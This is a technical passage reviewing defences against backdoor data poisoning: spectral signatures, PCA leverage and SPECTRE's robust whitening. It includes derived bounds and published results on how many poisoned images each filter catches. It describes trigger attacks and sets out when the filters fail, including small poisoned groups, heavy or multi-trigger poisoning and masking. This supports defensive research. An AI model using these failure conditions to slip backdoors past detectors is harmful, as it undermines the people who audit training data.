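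Even so, this is the closest thing to a published test of PCA leverage with several components. In a test with a one-pixel trigger and 250 poisoned images, the version with ordinary whitening removed 203 of the poisoned images, the first-component score removed 103, and the version with robust whitening removed 249.

### How much leverage can a poisoned group have?

Because total leverage is fixed, every outlier lowers the leverage of all the others, as Pham, McDonald and colleagues (2021) note in *Less is more*. This is why the cut-off used for brain scans missed nearly all the altered planes in the earlier calculation. The fixed total also limits the average leverage of any poisoned group, however far the group lies from the clean data.

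The limit is easy to work out. What follows is a calculation and not a published result, and it depends on three assumptions:

- The poisoned examples are so far from the clean ones that the first component points straight from one group's average to the other's, and the spread within each group is negligible on that component.
- On the other Q − 1 retained components, poisoned examples have the same average and spread as clean ones.
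- Fewer than half of the examples are poisoned.

Let Δ be the distance between the two averages. Centring places the average of the whole class at zero, so the clean examples score −εΔ on the first component and the poisoned ones score (1 − ε)Δ. There are n(1 − ε) clean examples and nε poisoned ones, so the squared scores add up to

n(1 − ε)(εΔ)² + nε((1 − ε)Δ)² = nε(1 − ε)Δ²

Dividing by n gives ε(1 − ε)Δ², which is also the amount that the gap between the groups adds to the variance in the proof by Tran and colleagues. Each poisoned example's share of the total is

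((1 − ε)Δ)² / (nε(1 − ε)Δ²) = (1 − ε)/(nε)

The distance Δ has cancelled out. Moving the poisoned group further away raises its squared scores, but it raises the total in the same proportion. On each of the other components, the poisoned examples have an average share of 1/n, the same as everyone else. Adding these shares gives

average leverage of a poisoned example = ((1 − ε)/ε + Q − 1)/n

For the 500 altered planes among 5,500 images, ε is 1/11 and (1 − ε)/ε is 10. The planes' average leverage is ten times the class mean with one component, but only 1.6 times with 15 components, the case calculated earlier.

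Now suppose that the defender flags every example whose leverage is more than four times the mean, which is 4Q/n. The average poisoned example passes this threshold only if

(1 − ε)/ε + Q − 1 > 4Q

Since (1 − ε)/ε equals 1/ε − 1, this simplifies to 1/ε > 3Q + 2, or

ε < 1/(3Q + 2)

The table shows what this means for a class with 5,000 clean images.

| Components kept (Q) | Largest poisoned share | Largest number of poisoned images |
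|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1,250 |
| 3 | 9.1% | 500 |
| 5 | 5.9% | 312 |
| 10 | 3.1% | 161 |
| 15 | 2.1% | 108 |
| 50 | 0.7% | 33 |

With 15 components, both the 250 and the 500 poisoned images that Tran and colleagues used exceed the limit. A threshold of four times the median is somewhat easier to reach, but the difference is small when Q is large. With ten components and normally distributed data, this threshold raises the largest poisoned share from 3.1% to about 3.8%.

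The first assumption makes the formula an upper bound, because any spread within the groups along the first component lowers the poisoned examples' share of the total leverage. Figures from Tran and colleagues give an idea of how close a real attack comes to this bound. Adding the planes moved the class average by 6.2 units. Since the planes made up one-eleventh of the class, their average must have been about 68 units from the birds' average. If the first component pointed along the line between these two averages, the planes accounted for at least 74% of the total leverage on it, so their average one-component leverage was at least 8.1 times the mean, compared with an upper bound of ten.

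The second assumption is more doubtful. In one attack with 500 poisoned images, Hayase and colleagues found that the poisoned representations varied strongly in many directions after robust whitening. Such a group could account for most of the variation on several components, which would raise its average leverage above what the formula predicts. That average could never exceed 1/ε times the mean, or 11 times for the altered planes, because the group can't have more than the total leverage of Q. Poisoned representations could also be more alike than clean ones. If they all stayed at the class average on the other components, the limit would fall to 1/(4Q + 1), or 2.4% for ten components.

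A defender can avoid thresholds by removing a fixed number of examples, as Tran and colleagues do, but extra components still make the ranking worse. Suppose the three assumptions hold for the altered planes and scores on the other components are normally distributed. Removing the 750 images with the highest leverage would then catch all 500 altered planes with one component, about 76% with ten and about 38% with fifty. Removing 750 images at random would catch 14%.

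## How many backdoored images does the score catch, and how many clean ones does it discard?

Researchers have tested the spectral-signature score far more often than PCA leverage. The two rank the images of a class identically when the defender keeps one component, so these tests are the best available evidence on one-component leverage. In the original experiments, the score caught nearly all the poisoned images. Results were much less consistent in later tests with other kinds of trigger, and in most of those tests the great majority of the removed images were clean.

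### The original experiments

Tran and colleagues used eight pairs of classes, such as planes labelled "bird" or ships labelled "frog". Their triggers were a single pixel, an X or an L, mostly with a random colour and position. The full results cover 18 backdoors, each tested once with 250 and once with 500 poisoned images added to the 5,000 in the target class. The network was a ResNet, an image classifier built from repeated blocks called residual units, and they took the representations from the second-to-last unit.

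The filter removed every poisoned image in 20 of the 36 runs. In the worst run, it missed 57 of 250, a catch rate of 77%. The filter missed the most images where the backdoor was weakest. In the worst run, only 74% of test images with the trigger had fooled the network before filtering. In the runs where this attack success rate was at least 90%, the filter missed no more than four poisoned images. That fits the idea that the score works because the network amplifies the trigger.

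Retraining on the remaining images reduced the attack success rate from 74–99.9% to 0–8.3%. Where the rate stayed near 8%, a network trained only on clean data made the same mistake on 7–8% of the images, so these figures don't mean that a backdoor survived. Across all 36 runs, the retrained network was at most 1.5 percentage points worse than the clean one. Even the 57 backdoored images that remained were too few to reinstall the backdoor.

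The paper doesn't report how many clean images the filter discards, but we can calculate a minimum from the algorithm. With 500 poisoned images and a limit of 500, the filter removes 7,500 images. At least 7,000 of them are clean, which is 14% of the clean training set. With 250 poisoned images, the filter discards at least 7% of the clean set. Losing these images had little effect on accuracy on CIFAR-10. The retrained networks classified 92.2% to 93.0% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 92.7% for a network trained on clean data.

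Results were similar on VGG, an older type of network without the ResNet's shortcuts between layers. Tran and colleagues tested VGG only with 500 poisoned images, because 250 often failed to install the backdoor. The filter removed all of them in 13 of 18 runs and left 23 in the worst run.

Tran and colleagues picked the layer where the filter worked best on average, which favoured the filter because a defender could not have known which layer that was. This probably matters little, since the method worked on many of the later layers. The choice of score mattered more. As described earlier, raw pixels and vector lengths did not separate poisoned images from clean ones well. Tran and colleagues also tried related filters designed to protect a model's overall accuracy, but these did not reliably find the poisoned images either.

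### Mixed classes and harmless outliers

A class can contain several natural groups, and the differences between them might make poisoned images harder to detect. To test this, Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into a class called "pets" and added altered images of cars to it. The filter caught every altered car image in all eight runs. When they instead labelled altered images of pets "automobile", at most six poisoned images remained after filtering.

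This test was harder than it may seem because the difference between cats and dogs could have dominated the first component. Two large groups add more variance to a class than a large and a small group the same distance apart. The difference evidently didn't dominate, perhaps because training a network to give both animals the same label does little to keep their representations apart.

Conference reviewers wanted more evidence from Tran and colleagues, and one remained concerned after reading their reply because nobody had checked whether harmless outliers would fool the algorithm. The reviewer wrote that Great Danes and chihuahuas look very different but there are many breeds in between, so a class of dogs has high variance without splitting into separate groups. The pets experiment doesn't settle this concern because it used equal numbers of cats and dogs. A small, distinctive group of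 clean images is more worrying, since the filter could fail to distinguish it from a small group of poisoned ones.

### Six attacks with 150 poisoned images

All the triggers in the original experiments were small fixed marks on mislabelled images. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) tested the score on a wider range of attacks in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*. They poisoned 150 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, or about 3% of the target class, and trained a small 20-layer ResNet. The figures in the table are averages over three runs, except those in the last column, which are calculated from the other columns.

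| Attack | Trigger | Poisoned images caught | Clean images lost | Attack success before filtering | Attack success after retraining | Poisoned share of removed images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | Small patch | 98.0% | 4.2% | 99.9% | 1.3% | 1 in 15 |
| CL | Used on correctly labelled images | 94.4% | 4.2% | 93.6% | 40.8% | 1 in 16 |
| Dynamic | Differs from image to image | 87.8% | 4.3% | 97.5% | 72.4% | 1 in 17 |
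| ISSBA | Faint, and differs from image to image | 63.5% | 4.3% | 95.3% | 1.1% | 1 in 24 |
| TaCT | Works only on certain source classes | 62.9% | 4.3% | 96.5% | 96.4% | 1 in 24 |
| Blend | Second picture overlaid at 20% opacity | 53.8% | 4.4% | 89.0% | 58.6% | 1 in 28 |

The last column is the filter's precision, the share of removed images that were really poisoned. Clean images outnumbered poisoned ones by more than 300 to one, so even with a clean loss of about 4%, most of the removed images were clean. According to the paper's appendix, the filter removed one and a half times the number of poisoned images from every class, which is 225 images from each of ten classes, or 2,250 in all. In the BadNet test, 147 of these were poisoned and about 2,100 were clean, which matches the reported clean loss of 4.2%.

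Even with a perfect ranking, at most 1 in 15 of the removed images could have been poisoned, because only one class contained poison. The nine classes without poison account for 2,025 of the clean images removed. Within the target class, 65% of the removed images were poisoned for BadNet and 36% for Blend. A defender who knew which class to filter would have lost fewer than 150 clean images in either case. Removing 225 images at random from the target class would have caught only about 4% of the poison, so the score was informative even against Blend.

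The catch rate alone did not reliably predict whether the backdoor survived. The filter caught 94% of the CL images, leaving about eight on average, yet the attack still succeeded 41% of the time after retraining. It caught only 64% of the ISSBA images, but that attack almost disappeared. Some attacks apparently need far fewer examples than others. The filter may also have worked in some runs and failed in others, which the averages would not show.

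These figures are closer to a best case than a typical one. Random flips and crops during training can change how well a filter works, so Qi and colleagues trained networks with and without them and reported whichever result was better for the defence. Adding more poisoned images didn't reliably make them easier to find. With 300 poisoned images, the catch rate rose to 100% for BadNet and CL but fell to 19% for ISSBA, and the filter discarded roughly twice as many clean images.

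The same group, Qi and colleagues, later repeated several of these attacks on ResNet18, which has about 40 times as many parameters, while testing the proactive defence introduced earlier. The score again caught every BadNet image. Its catch rate rose from 54% to 92% for Blend, but fell from 94% to 59% for CL and from 63% to 25% for TaCT. It caught only 18% of the images in Trojan, another attack with false labels, which still had a 99.8% success rate after retraining.

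The results also varied between runs of the same experiment. For CL, the standard deviation of the catch rate over three runs was 34 percentage points. A defender usually trains the network once and cannot tell whether that run was lucky. Of the attacks that both comparisons cover, the score worked consistently well only against BadNet, the one most like the attacks in the original paper.

### The filter needs an estimate of the poison

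In these comparisons, the researchers set the filter's limit from the number of images they had poisoned, which a real defender doesn't know. Suppose 150 images are poisoned and the defender sets the limit at 50. The filter then removes 75 images from each class, so it catches at most half the poisoned ones. If the limit is 500, it removes 7,500 images in total, of which at most one in 50 is poisoned.

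Guessing does the most harm when there is no attack. On clean data, the filter discarded 15% of the training set in both comparisons, which is what a limit of 500 per class would produce. Accuracy on ordinary test images fell from 92.0% to 90.9% on the smaller network and from 94.1% to 91.3% on ResNet18.

The filter also discards more clean images as the amount of poison grows. With ten classes and an allowance of 1.5 times the true number of poisoned images, it discards roughly 14% of the clean images for every 1% of the training set that is poisoned. In the ResNet18 comparison, the filter caught 87% of the images poisoned by WaNet, an attack that slightly warps each picture, but discarded 48% of the clean ones. The attack success rate fell to 3.6%, and accuracy fell from 93.0% to 87.4%.

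The filter discards more clean images when there are more classes, because the allowance applies to each class. On GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic-sign photographs with 43 classes, it caught 98% of BadNet images but discarded 38% of the clean ones. It discarded 39% when no images were poisoned.

Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) show in *SAGE* that a low attack success rate is not enough to judge a filter. In one of their tests, two filters each reduced an attack's success rate to 5%, but one removed about 900 images and the other about 20,000, or 40% of the training set. They therefore report how many images each filter removed and how many of those were clean. They also note that filters that work without verified examples, including spectral signatures, tend to discard a lot of clean data.

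### Tests from 2026

The 2018 score is now mostly a baseline for newer methods. *SCR* (2026) compares backdoor detectors on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, including SPECTRE but not the 2018 score. Its own detector, which uses clean reference data, caught an average of 99.7% of poisoned images on CIFAR-10 and discarded 2.0% of clean ones.

*Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (Tamang, 2026) contains the most detailed recent test of the original score. Tamang used a white 3×3-pixel square as the trigger on mislabelled images from CIFAR-10 and PneumoniaMNIST, a collection of small chest X-rays in two classes. Tamang poisoned 1%, 5% or 10% of the training set and trained five networks at each rate. The attack success rate was at least 92% throughout.

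Tamang measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 normally means perfect separation. Here, even a score that separated the images perfectly would give an AUROC below 1, because Tamang replaced each score with its percentile rank within its class before pooling the classes. Some images must rank at the top of every class, even a class with no poisoned images, so some clean images will rank above some poisoned ones.

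The known class sizes and poisoning rates make it possible to correct for this. The last two columns of the table are calculations from Tamang's figures, not published results.

| Dataset and poisoning rate | Poisoned share of target class (ε) | Reported AUROC | Highest possible AUROC | AUROC within target class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1% | 9% | 0.934 | 0.959 | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-10, 5% | 33% | 0.811 | 0.851 | 0.94 |
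| CIFAR-10, 10% | 50% | 0.545 | 0.778 | 0.58 |
| Chest X-rays, 1% | 4% | 0.986 | 0.986 | 1.00 |
| Chest X-rays, 5% | 16% | 0.940 | 0.941 | 1.00 |
| Chest X-rays, 10% | 28% | 0.894 | 0.900 | 0.99 |

The score therefore did much better than the reported figures suggest. On the chest X-rays, it separated poisoned from clean images almost perfectly within the target class at every rate. On CIFAR-10, most of the apparent decline between 1% and 5% comes from how Tamang pooled the ranks.

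Pooling hurts a defender who filters every class in the same way. In one chest X-ray run with 235 poisoned images, Tamang flagged the 235 images with the highest percentile ranks and caught only 31% of the poison. The top 5% of the target class contained only about 72 images, so the filter could hardly have caught more. The rest of the flagged images came from the other class, which had no poisoned images.

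The score does fail on CIFAR-10 at 10%. Tamang does not explain why, but the score's formula suggests a reason. Half the target class was poisoned, so the class average lay midway between the poisoned and clean groups. The two groups were then about equally far from the average and differed only in direction, and squaring the projections removed that difference.

The same problem probably affected *PSBD* (2024), which reports that spectral signatures failed against every attack it tested on CIFAR-10 while flagging many clean images. All but one of those attacks poisoned 10% of the training set. At that rate, one and a half times the number of poisoned images is 7,500, more than an unpoisoned class contains. Such results show that the score fails under very heavy poisoning, but they are weak evidence of how it performs when an attacker poisons a few hundred images.

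The filter also did poorly in two other recent tests. In *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks* (2026), a paper on spoken-command recognition, it removed 70% of the poisoned recordings and 43% of the clean ones. The attack still succeeded 99.5% of the time, and accuracy fell from 87% to 71%.

*Lightweight Spectral Subspace Filtering for Trojan-Resilient AI Inference Engines* (November 2026) tested an attack on CIFAR-10 that used several triggers at once. It gave every defence a set of clean images and some examples with the triggers, which is more than the 2018 method requires. Filtering by spectral signatures reduced the attack success rate from at least 94% to between 12% and 18%. The paper's own method reduced it to 4% or less.

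### Which results apply to PCA leverage

One-component PCA leverage would have removed the same images as the spectral-signature score in Tran and colleagues' experiments and in both comparisons by Qi and colleagues, because each filter removed a fixed number of images. Tamang's results also apply to one-component leverage, because they depend only on the ranking within each class.

The equivalence doesn't help a defender decide which class to filter. Most of the clean images discarded in these tests came from classes the attacker hadn't poisoned, so choosing the right class would save more of them than a better ranking would. Raw scores give some indication of which class the attacker chose, but a defender using leverage would also have to look at the singular values to get it.

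These catch rates may not hold for leverage with several components. The limit on a poisoned group's leverage, worked out earlier, suggests keeping few components, but in the only comparable test, Hayase and colleagues found that ordinary whitening worked better with several.

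## What happens when poisoned examples are too few to shape the leading components?

The spectral-signature score and one-component PCA leverage work only if the poisoned examples turn the first principal component towards themselves, which depends on how many there are and how far they lie from the clean examples. If an attacker uses only a few dozen poisoned examples, the first component may describe ordinary differences between clean images, and the filter then discards clean images and keeps the poisoned ones.

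Attacks this small can still work. Hayase and colleagues added 62 poisoned images to a CIFAR-10 class. Each had a correct label, a trigger and a small distortion that made it harder to recognise. The trigger then fooled the network 86% of the time, and filtering on the first component removed none of the 62 images.

### How far apart the groups must be

Tran and colleagues prove a lemma about when the first component is certain to separate the two groups. As before, Δ is the distance between the average clean representation and the average poisoned one. Let σ² be an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. If

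Δ² ≥ 6σ²/ε

then there is a cut-off on the first component such that less than a fraction ε of the clean examples lie beyond it and less than a fraction ε of the poisoned ones lie inside it. The required distance grows as the poisoned share shrinks.

| Poisoned share (ε) | Poisoned images alongside 5,000 clean ones | Distance that guarantees separation |
|---|---|---|
| 9.1% | 500 | 8σ |
| 5% | 263 | 11σ |
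| 1% | 51 | 24σ |
| 0.3% | 15 | 45σ |

The proof starts from the variance that the gap between the groups adds along the line joining their averages, which is ε(1 − ε)Δ². The first component has at least as much variance as any other direction, so its variance is at least this large. At most σ² of it can come from variation within the groups, and the gap must supply the rest. Let d be the distance between the two averages as measured along the first component. Then

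ε(1 − ε)d² ≥ ε(1 − ε)Δ² − σ²

If Δ² is at least 6σ²/ε, then d² is at least two-thirds of Δ², and so at least 4σ²/ε. The averages are therefore at least 2σ/√ε apart on the first component.

The last step uses Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution: at most a fraction σ²/t² of the examples can lie more than t from their average. Setting t to σ/√ε makes this fraction ε, so nearly all of each group lies within σ/√ε of its own average, and a cut-off fits between them. (This glosses over the fact that the score measures distance from the average of the whole class. When ε is small, that is almost the same as the clean average.)

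Even with this guarantee, almost 50 clean images could lie beyond the cut-off in a dataset of 50 poisoned images and 5,000 clean ones. A filter that removes 75 images might remove all of those clean images first and catch only about half of the poisoned ones.

However, the condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the filter may still work when it doesn't hold. Chebyshev's inequality covers even very odd distributions, and real representations are usually better behaved. In the first example, the altered planes' average was about 68 units from the birds' average, and the birds' largest singular value, 1,194, corresponds to a standard deviation of 16.9. That distance is about 4σ, half of what the lemma requires for 500 poisoned images, yet the first component separated the two groups clearly. The altered cars among the cats were 5.6σ away, which is also too close for the guarantee.

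### From 500 poisoned images to 50

The singular values that Tran and colleagues report give a more realistic estimate of when the first component stops working. If m poisoned images join 5,000 clean ones, the gap between the groups adds

5,000m/(5,000 + m) × Δ²

to the sum of squared scores along its direction. The square root of this is the singular value that the gap would produce by itself. The poisoned group takes over the first component roughly when that value exceeds the largest singular value of the clean images. The table below is a calculation from the published figures and not an experimental result.

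| Poisoned images | Planes among birds | Cars among cats |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1,453 | 1,722 |
| 250 | 1,051 | 1,246 |
| 125 | 752 | 892 |
| 50 | 479 | 568 |
| Clean images' three largest singular values | 1,194, 1,116, 968 | 1,017, 892, 878 |

With 50 altered planes, the gap's singular value is about half the birds' third-largest singular value, so the first three components would miss the planes. The break-even point is about 327 images for the planes and 164 for the cars.

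These numbers rest on three assumptions. The first is that the published singular values come from runs with 500 poisoned images. Tran and colleagues don't give the number of images next to those values, but 500 is a safe inference. With 250 images, the same shift in the class average would imply a gap large enough to produce a singular value of about 2,007 for the planes, but the measured value was 1,613.

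The second assumption is that the distance stays the same as the number of poisoned images falls. It probably shrinks, because training on fewer images with the trigger should amplify the trigger less. With 250 altered plane images, the network did not learn the backdoor properly. If the distance does shrink, the break-even points are too low.

The third assumption makes the break-even points too high, because the calculation ignores variation among the clean images along the line between the two groups, which would add to the gap's singular value. With 500 planes, the measured singular value exceeds the calculated one by enough to allow a standard deviation of up to about 9.5 units within the groups along that line. Including that much variation would lower the break-even point to about 215 planes, and a similar adjustment gives 77 cars. With fifty planes, the gap's singular value would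 still be below that of the birds' third component.

Experiments show a similar collapse. Hayase and colleagues added a coloured pixel to pictures of trucks and labelled them "deer". The first-component filter removed 471 of 500 poisoned images, 103 of 250 and none of 125. When they repeated the test with nine other pairs of classes, the filter caught between 195 and 491 of 500 poisoned images. With 125 poisoned images, it caught 94 for one pair and at most 15 for each of the others. Tran and colleagues had much better results with 250 poisoned images, possibly because their triggers moved the representations further.

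A filter that misses the poisoned images can also make the attack stronger. With 125 altered trucks, the filter discarded nearly 190 real deer and no poisoned images, which raised the poisoned share of the class. The attack success rate rose from 63% to 83% after retraining. Each figure comes from a single training run, so chance may explain part of the rise.

### Keeping more components

If the poisoned group's direction is no longer the first component, a defender can include more components in the score. Le and colleagues tested this on models that summarize program code, using the spectral-signature score with 1 to 50 components. When 1% of the data was poisoned, the attack still succeeded 98% of the time on average after filtering with one, two or three components, but only 11% of the time with ten or more. At poisoning rates of 5% and 10%, fewer components did slightly better, though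 the differences were well within the margin of error. The filter removed 10% or 15% of the data in every test. In the 1% case, that was at least ten times the amount of poison, so the ranking did not need to be very precise.

*Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025) also reports that spectral signatures do worse when poisoned examples are scarce. It measures performance by F1-score, which combines the catch rate with precision. This is weaker evidence, because precision tends to rise with the amount of poison even if the ranking is no better.

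A small poisoned group is in one way easier to find with PCA leverage, because the upper limit on its average leverage is higher. By the formula worked out earlier, 50 poisoned images among 5,000 clean ones could average up to about 11 times the mean leverage with ten components, provided that their direction is among the ten. If the birds varied along the planes' direction with a standard deviation of 9.5, 50 planes would average about 4.3 times the mean.

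The direction that separates the poisoned examples may well not be among the ten leading components. In one test by Hayase and colleagues, with 31 poisoned images divided between two different pixel triggers, their filter needed at least 85 components to work. With 85 components, even if all 31 images formed a single tight group, their average leverage could be at most 2.9 times the mean, so a threshold of four times the mean would miss a typical one.

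Ranking the images could still work in that case. If clean scores were normally distributed, the clean images' squared score distances would average about 85, with a standard deviation of 13, while those of poisoned images at the upper bound would average 245. However, Hayase and colleagues found that clean data can have heavy tails on the minor components, so some clean images have extreme scores there and would also have high leverage.

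### How SPECTRE finds small groups

The method of Hayase and colleagues, called SPECTRE, tries to measure how clean images vary and then looks for directions in which the whole class varies more than that. Once a network has supplied the representations, the method has five steps:

1. Take one class, centre its representations and keep their scores on the first k principal components.
2. Estimate the mean and covariance of the clean examples with a method that limits the influence of outliers.
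3. Whiten all the examples using these estimates.
4. Give each example a quantum-entropy (QUE) score, which measures its distance from the centre with extra weight on the most suspicious directions.
5. Remove the examples with the highest scores, taking one and a half times the assumed number of poisoned examples.

The first step is necessary because estimating covariance robustly requires far more examples than dimensions. The representations had 4,096 dimensions, and each class had only about 5,000 images.

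In the second step, SPECTRE pairs up the examples in the class and subtracts one of each pair from the other. Dividing the differences by √2 gives data with an average of zero and the same covariance as before. SPECTRE then searches for a quadratic function of the data whose variance is much larger than normally distributed data would produce. If it finds one, it discards the examples for which the function takes extreme values and starts again. When it finds none, it accepts the covariance of the remaining data. It then estimates the mean by repeatedly discarding examples that lie too far out along the direction of greatest variance.

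If k, the number of components kept, is too small, the poisoned group's direction may be missing, but if k is too large, heavy tails on the minor components can distort the covariance estimate. In one attack with 500 correctly labelled images, the filter worked only when k was at most about 55, so no single value would have worked for both this attack and the one that needed 85.

SPECTRE therefore tries every k up to a maximum. For each k, it runs the filter, computes the covariance of the remaining examples, uses it to whiten the whole class, and calculates the average QUE score. It keeps the k with the highest average. If the filter has removed the right examples, the covariance describes clean data, and the removed examples should stand out against it. Over a range of attacks, this removed 98% of the poisoned images on average and 87% in the worst case. Fixing k at 20 removed 77% on average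 and 0% in the worst case, while fixing it at 100 removed 87% on average and 4% in the worst case.

### The QUE score

*Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection* (Dong, Hopkins and Li, 2019) introduced the score for outliers that don't all lie in the same direction. If clean data have a variance of at most about 1 in every direction, outliers must be the cause of any variance well above 1. A score based only on the direction of highest variance ignores the others, while one that weights all directions equally can fail to distinguish a small group of outliers from ordinary variation.

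The QUE score is a compromise between the two. Let λ_j be the variance of the whitened data along their j-th principal component, with λ₁ the largest, and let z_ij be the score of example i on that component. In the version that Hayase and colleagues use, the QUE score is the weighted average of the squares z_ij², with weights

w_j = exp(α(λ_j − 1)/(λ₁ − 1))

The parameter α controls how strongly the score favours the top directions. At α = 0 all the weights are equal, and as α grows the score approaches the squared projection on the top direction alone. (Quantum entropy measures how evenly the weights are spread. The weights that Dong and colleagues use are the best trade-off between high variance and high entropy.)

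Hayase and colleagues set α to 4. The top direction then has a weight of e⁴, or about 55, while a direction with a variance of 1, as expected of clean data, has a weight of 1. If only the top one of 50 directions has extra variance, it receives a little over half of the total weight.

Two of their attacks show that both extremes, scoring by the top direction alone and weighting all directions equally, can miss many poisoned images. The first attack used 500 images with a one-pixel trigger. Scoring by the top direction alone missed 118 of them, because the poisoned images varied strongly in many directions and the top one was about 36 degrees away from the line between the groups. Weighting all directions equally missed three. The second attack used 62 images, divided among three pixel triggers, and most of their extra variance lay in a single direction. Scoring by the top direction missed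 five of these images, and equal weighting missed 22. The QUE score missed none in the first attack and five in the second.

### Why ordinary whitening loses the group

PCA leverage measures distance after ordinary whitening, so the poisoned images themselves affect the scale. Suppose that clean and poisoned images both have a standard deviation of c along the line between the groups, and that this direction is uncorrelated with the others. The variance of the whole class along it is then c² + ε(1 − ε)Δ², so ordinary whitening reduces the gap to

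Δ/√(c² + ε(1 − ε)Δ²)

standard deviations. A perfect robust estimate would divide by c alone and leave a gap of Δ/c. The table applies this to the altered planes, taking c as 9.5, the highest value that the published singular values allow.

| | 50 planes | 500 planes |
|---|---|---|
| Gap after ordinary whitening | 5.9 | 3.1 |
| Gap after robust whitening | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| Variance along the gap after ordinary whitening | 1 | 1 |
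| Variance along the gap after robust whitening | 1.5 | 5.3 |

Whitening with the contaminated covariance shrinks the gap by more than half when there are 500 planes. With 50 planes, it leaves most of the gap but removes the extra variance in the planes' direction, so PCA leverage gives that direction the same weight as every other. Robust whitening leaves the direction with an unusually high variance of 1.5, so the QUE score can give it more weight.

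SPECTRE with ordinary whitening should amount to PCA leverage over k components, so it gives a rough test of this. The table shows how many poisoned images each method removed in Hayase and colleagues' experiments.

| Attack | Poisoned images | First component only | Ordinary whitening | Robust whitening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel, false labels | 250 | 103 | 203 | 249 |
| One pixel, false labels | 125 | 0 | 51 | 124 |
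| Faint stripes, false labels | 250 | 2 | 105 | 248 |
| Faint stripes, false labels | 125 | 0 | 67 | 124 |
| Small distortion, correct labels | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| Small distortion, correct labels | 125 | 1 | 125 | 125 |
| Blended by a generative network, correct labels | 250 | 47 | 239 | 250 |
| Blended by a generative network, correct labels | 125 | 28 | 124 | 125 |

Ordinary whitening never did worse than the first component, and with 125 poisoned images it did far better. It was almost as good as robust whitening against the attacks with correct labels, but it caught only about half of the 125 images when the labels were false. Each method removed about 187 images in these tests, and removing that many at random would have caught about five poisoned ones.

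These results support using several components when poisoned examples are few. They also suggest that filtering by leverage would leave enough poison to matter in some attacks. It left 74 of the 125 one-pixel images in the training set, and 62 such images were enough for the attack to succeed a third of the time in an undefended network.

### How few is too few for robust whitening?

SPECTRE continued to work with much smaller groups. With the one-pixel trigger, it removed 59 of 62 poisoned images and 30 of 31, but none when there were only 15. That failure mattered little, because the attack succeeded only 7.5% of the time with 31 images and almost never with 15. The striped trigger was more effective, succeeding 32% of the time with 31 images, and SPECTRE removed 28 of those images. In Qi and colleagues' earlier comparison of six attacks, which used 150 poisoned images, SPECTRE detected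 96% to 100% of them.

Hayase and colleagues say that SPECTRE can remove backdoors completely whenever the benchmark attacks succeed, but their supplementary tests include exceptions. When they divided 125 poisoned images among three pixel triggers, SPECTRE caught none of the altered deer labelled "automobile" and only one of the altered dogs labelled "cat", although both attacks worked more than half the time. The researchers suspect that the network had merged the poisoned and clean representations before the layer they examined.

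SPECTRE also removes few clean images, because it filters only the class it estimates the attacker chose. It calculates the highest average QUE score for each class and selects the class where this is largest. It picked the right class in every test in which the attack succeeded more than a third of the time. With 250 poisoned one-pixel images, it removed 375 images, 126 of them clean. This was about 0.25% of the clean training set, compared with at least 7% for the original filter.

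Like the original filter, SPECTRE needs an estimate of how many examples are poisoned, and the experiments used the true number. Some class always has the highest average score, so the procedure as written would also discard images from a clean training set.

Wang and colleagues give a theoretical reason why robust whitening works on small poisoned groups. They assume that the clean and poisoned representations are both normally distributed, and that the poisoned ones vary less in every direction. The filter then removes nearly all the poison if the distance between the groups exceeds a constant times √(log(1/ε) + ξ), where ε is the poisoned share and ξ is a number below 1 that limits the poisoned group's variance. As ε falls from 5% to 0.3%, the distance required by the lemma of Tran and colleagues quadruples, but √log(1/ε) grows by only 39%.

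Robust whitening compares the gap with how much clean images vary in the direction of the gap, whereas the lemma compares it with their largest variance in any direction. Fifty altered planes 68 units from the birds would be only 4 standard deviations away by the lemma's measure, but at least 7 after robust whitening.

The theorem doesn't cover the experiments, though, because it requires on the order of k²/ε³ examples. For 20 components and a poisoned share of 5%, that is about three million before allowing for constants and logarithmic factors, while a CIFAR-10 class has only 5,000 images. The evidence that robust whitening works at this scale is therefore experimental.

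### Could kurtosis find the right component?

Choosing components by kurtosis, as the brain-scan software does, might help PCA leverage find poisoned examples when they are few. If a component pointed straight from the birds to 50 altered planes, and the birds varied along it with a standard deviation of 9.5, its excess kurtosis would be about 11, far above the software's cut-off. Keeping only a handful of such components would also avoid the dilution that comes with keeping 50 or 85.

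SPECTRE's covariance estimate already relies on a similar signal. For a single direction, the quadratic function in its second step has a variance of 1 plus half the excess kurtosis, so searching for a function with unusually high variance means searching for heavy tails. The good results of robust whitening therefore give the idea some indirect support.

One likely problem is that PCA chooses its directions by variance, and the direction that separates the groups may not match any of them. If that direction were spread equally across four components, each would capture only half of the gap between the groups, and its excess kurtosis would drop from 11 to about 1. Independent component analysis, the default in *Projection scrubbing*, might do better because it doesn't choose directions by variance.

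The other problem is that clean data has heavy tails on minor components, which made SPECTRE fail when k was too large. A filter based on kurtosis would tend to keep those components, and leverage would then flag unusual clean images. Nobody appears to have tested this filter on a backdoored network, although the test would take fairly little work because Hayase and colleagues have published their code and trained models.

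## What happens when poisoning is spread across many examples?

Adding poisoned examples helps the defender at first, because a larger group turns the first principal component further towards its own direction. Eventually, adding more examples poisoned in the same way makes them harder to detect, because they shift the average and covariance that define what counts as unusual. If the attacker uses several triggers or target classes, the poisoned examples may never form one large group, and each smaller group can be as hard to find as a small attack.

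### Masking and swamping

Most outlier scores compare an observation with the centre and spread of the whole dataset, including the outliers. Masking occurs when a group of outliers inflates the spread so much that its own members look ordinary, which lowers the catch rate. Swamping occurs when outliers pull the centre and covariance so far towards themselves that ordinary observations look extreme, which raises the clean loss.

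A large enough group can mask itself completely because of the limit on a group's leverage worked out earlier. If a fraction ε of the data sits at one distant point along a component, its squared score distance on that component is about (1 − ε)/ε, however far away the point is. The standard cut-off for one component is 2.24, or 5.02 when squared, so a group that makes up more than about a sixth of the data stays inside the cut-off at any distance.

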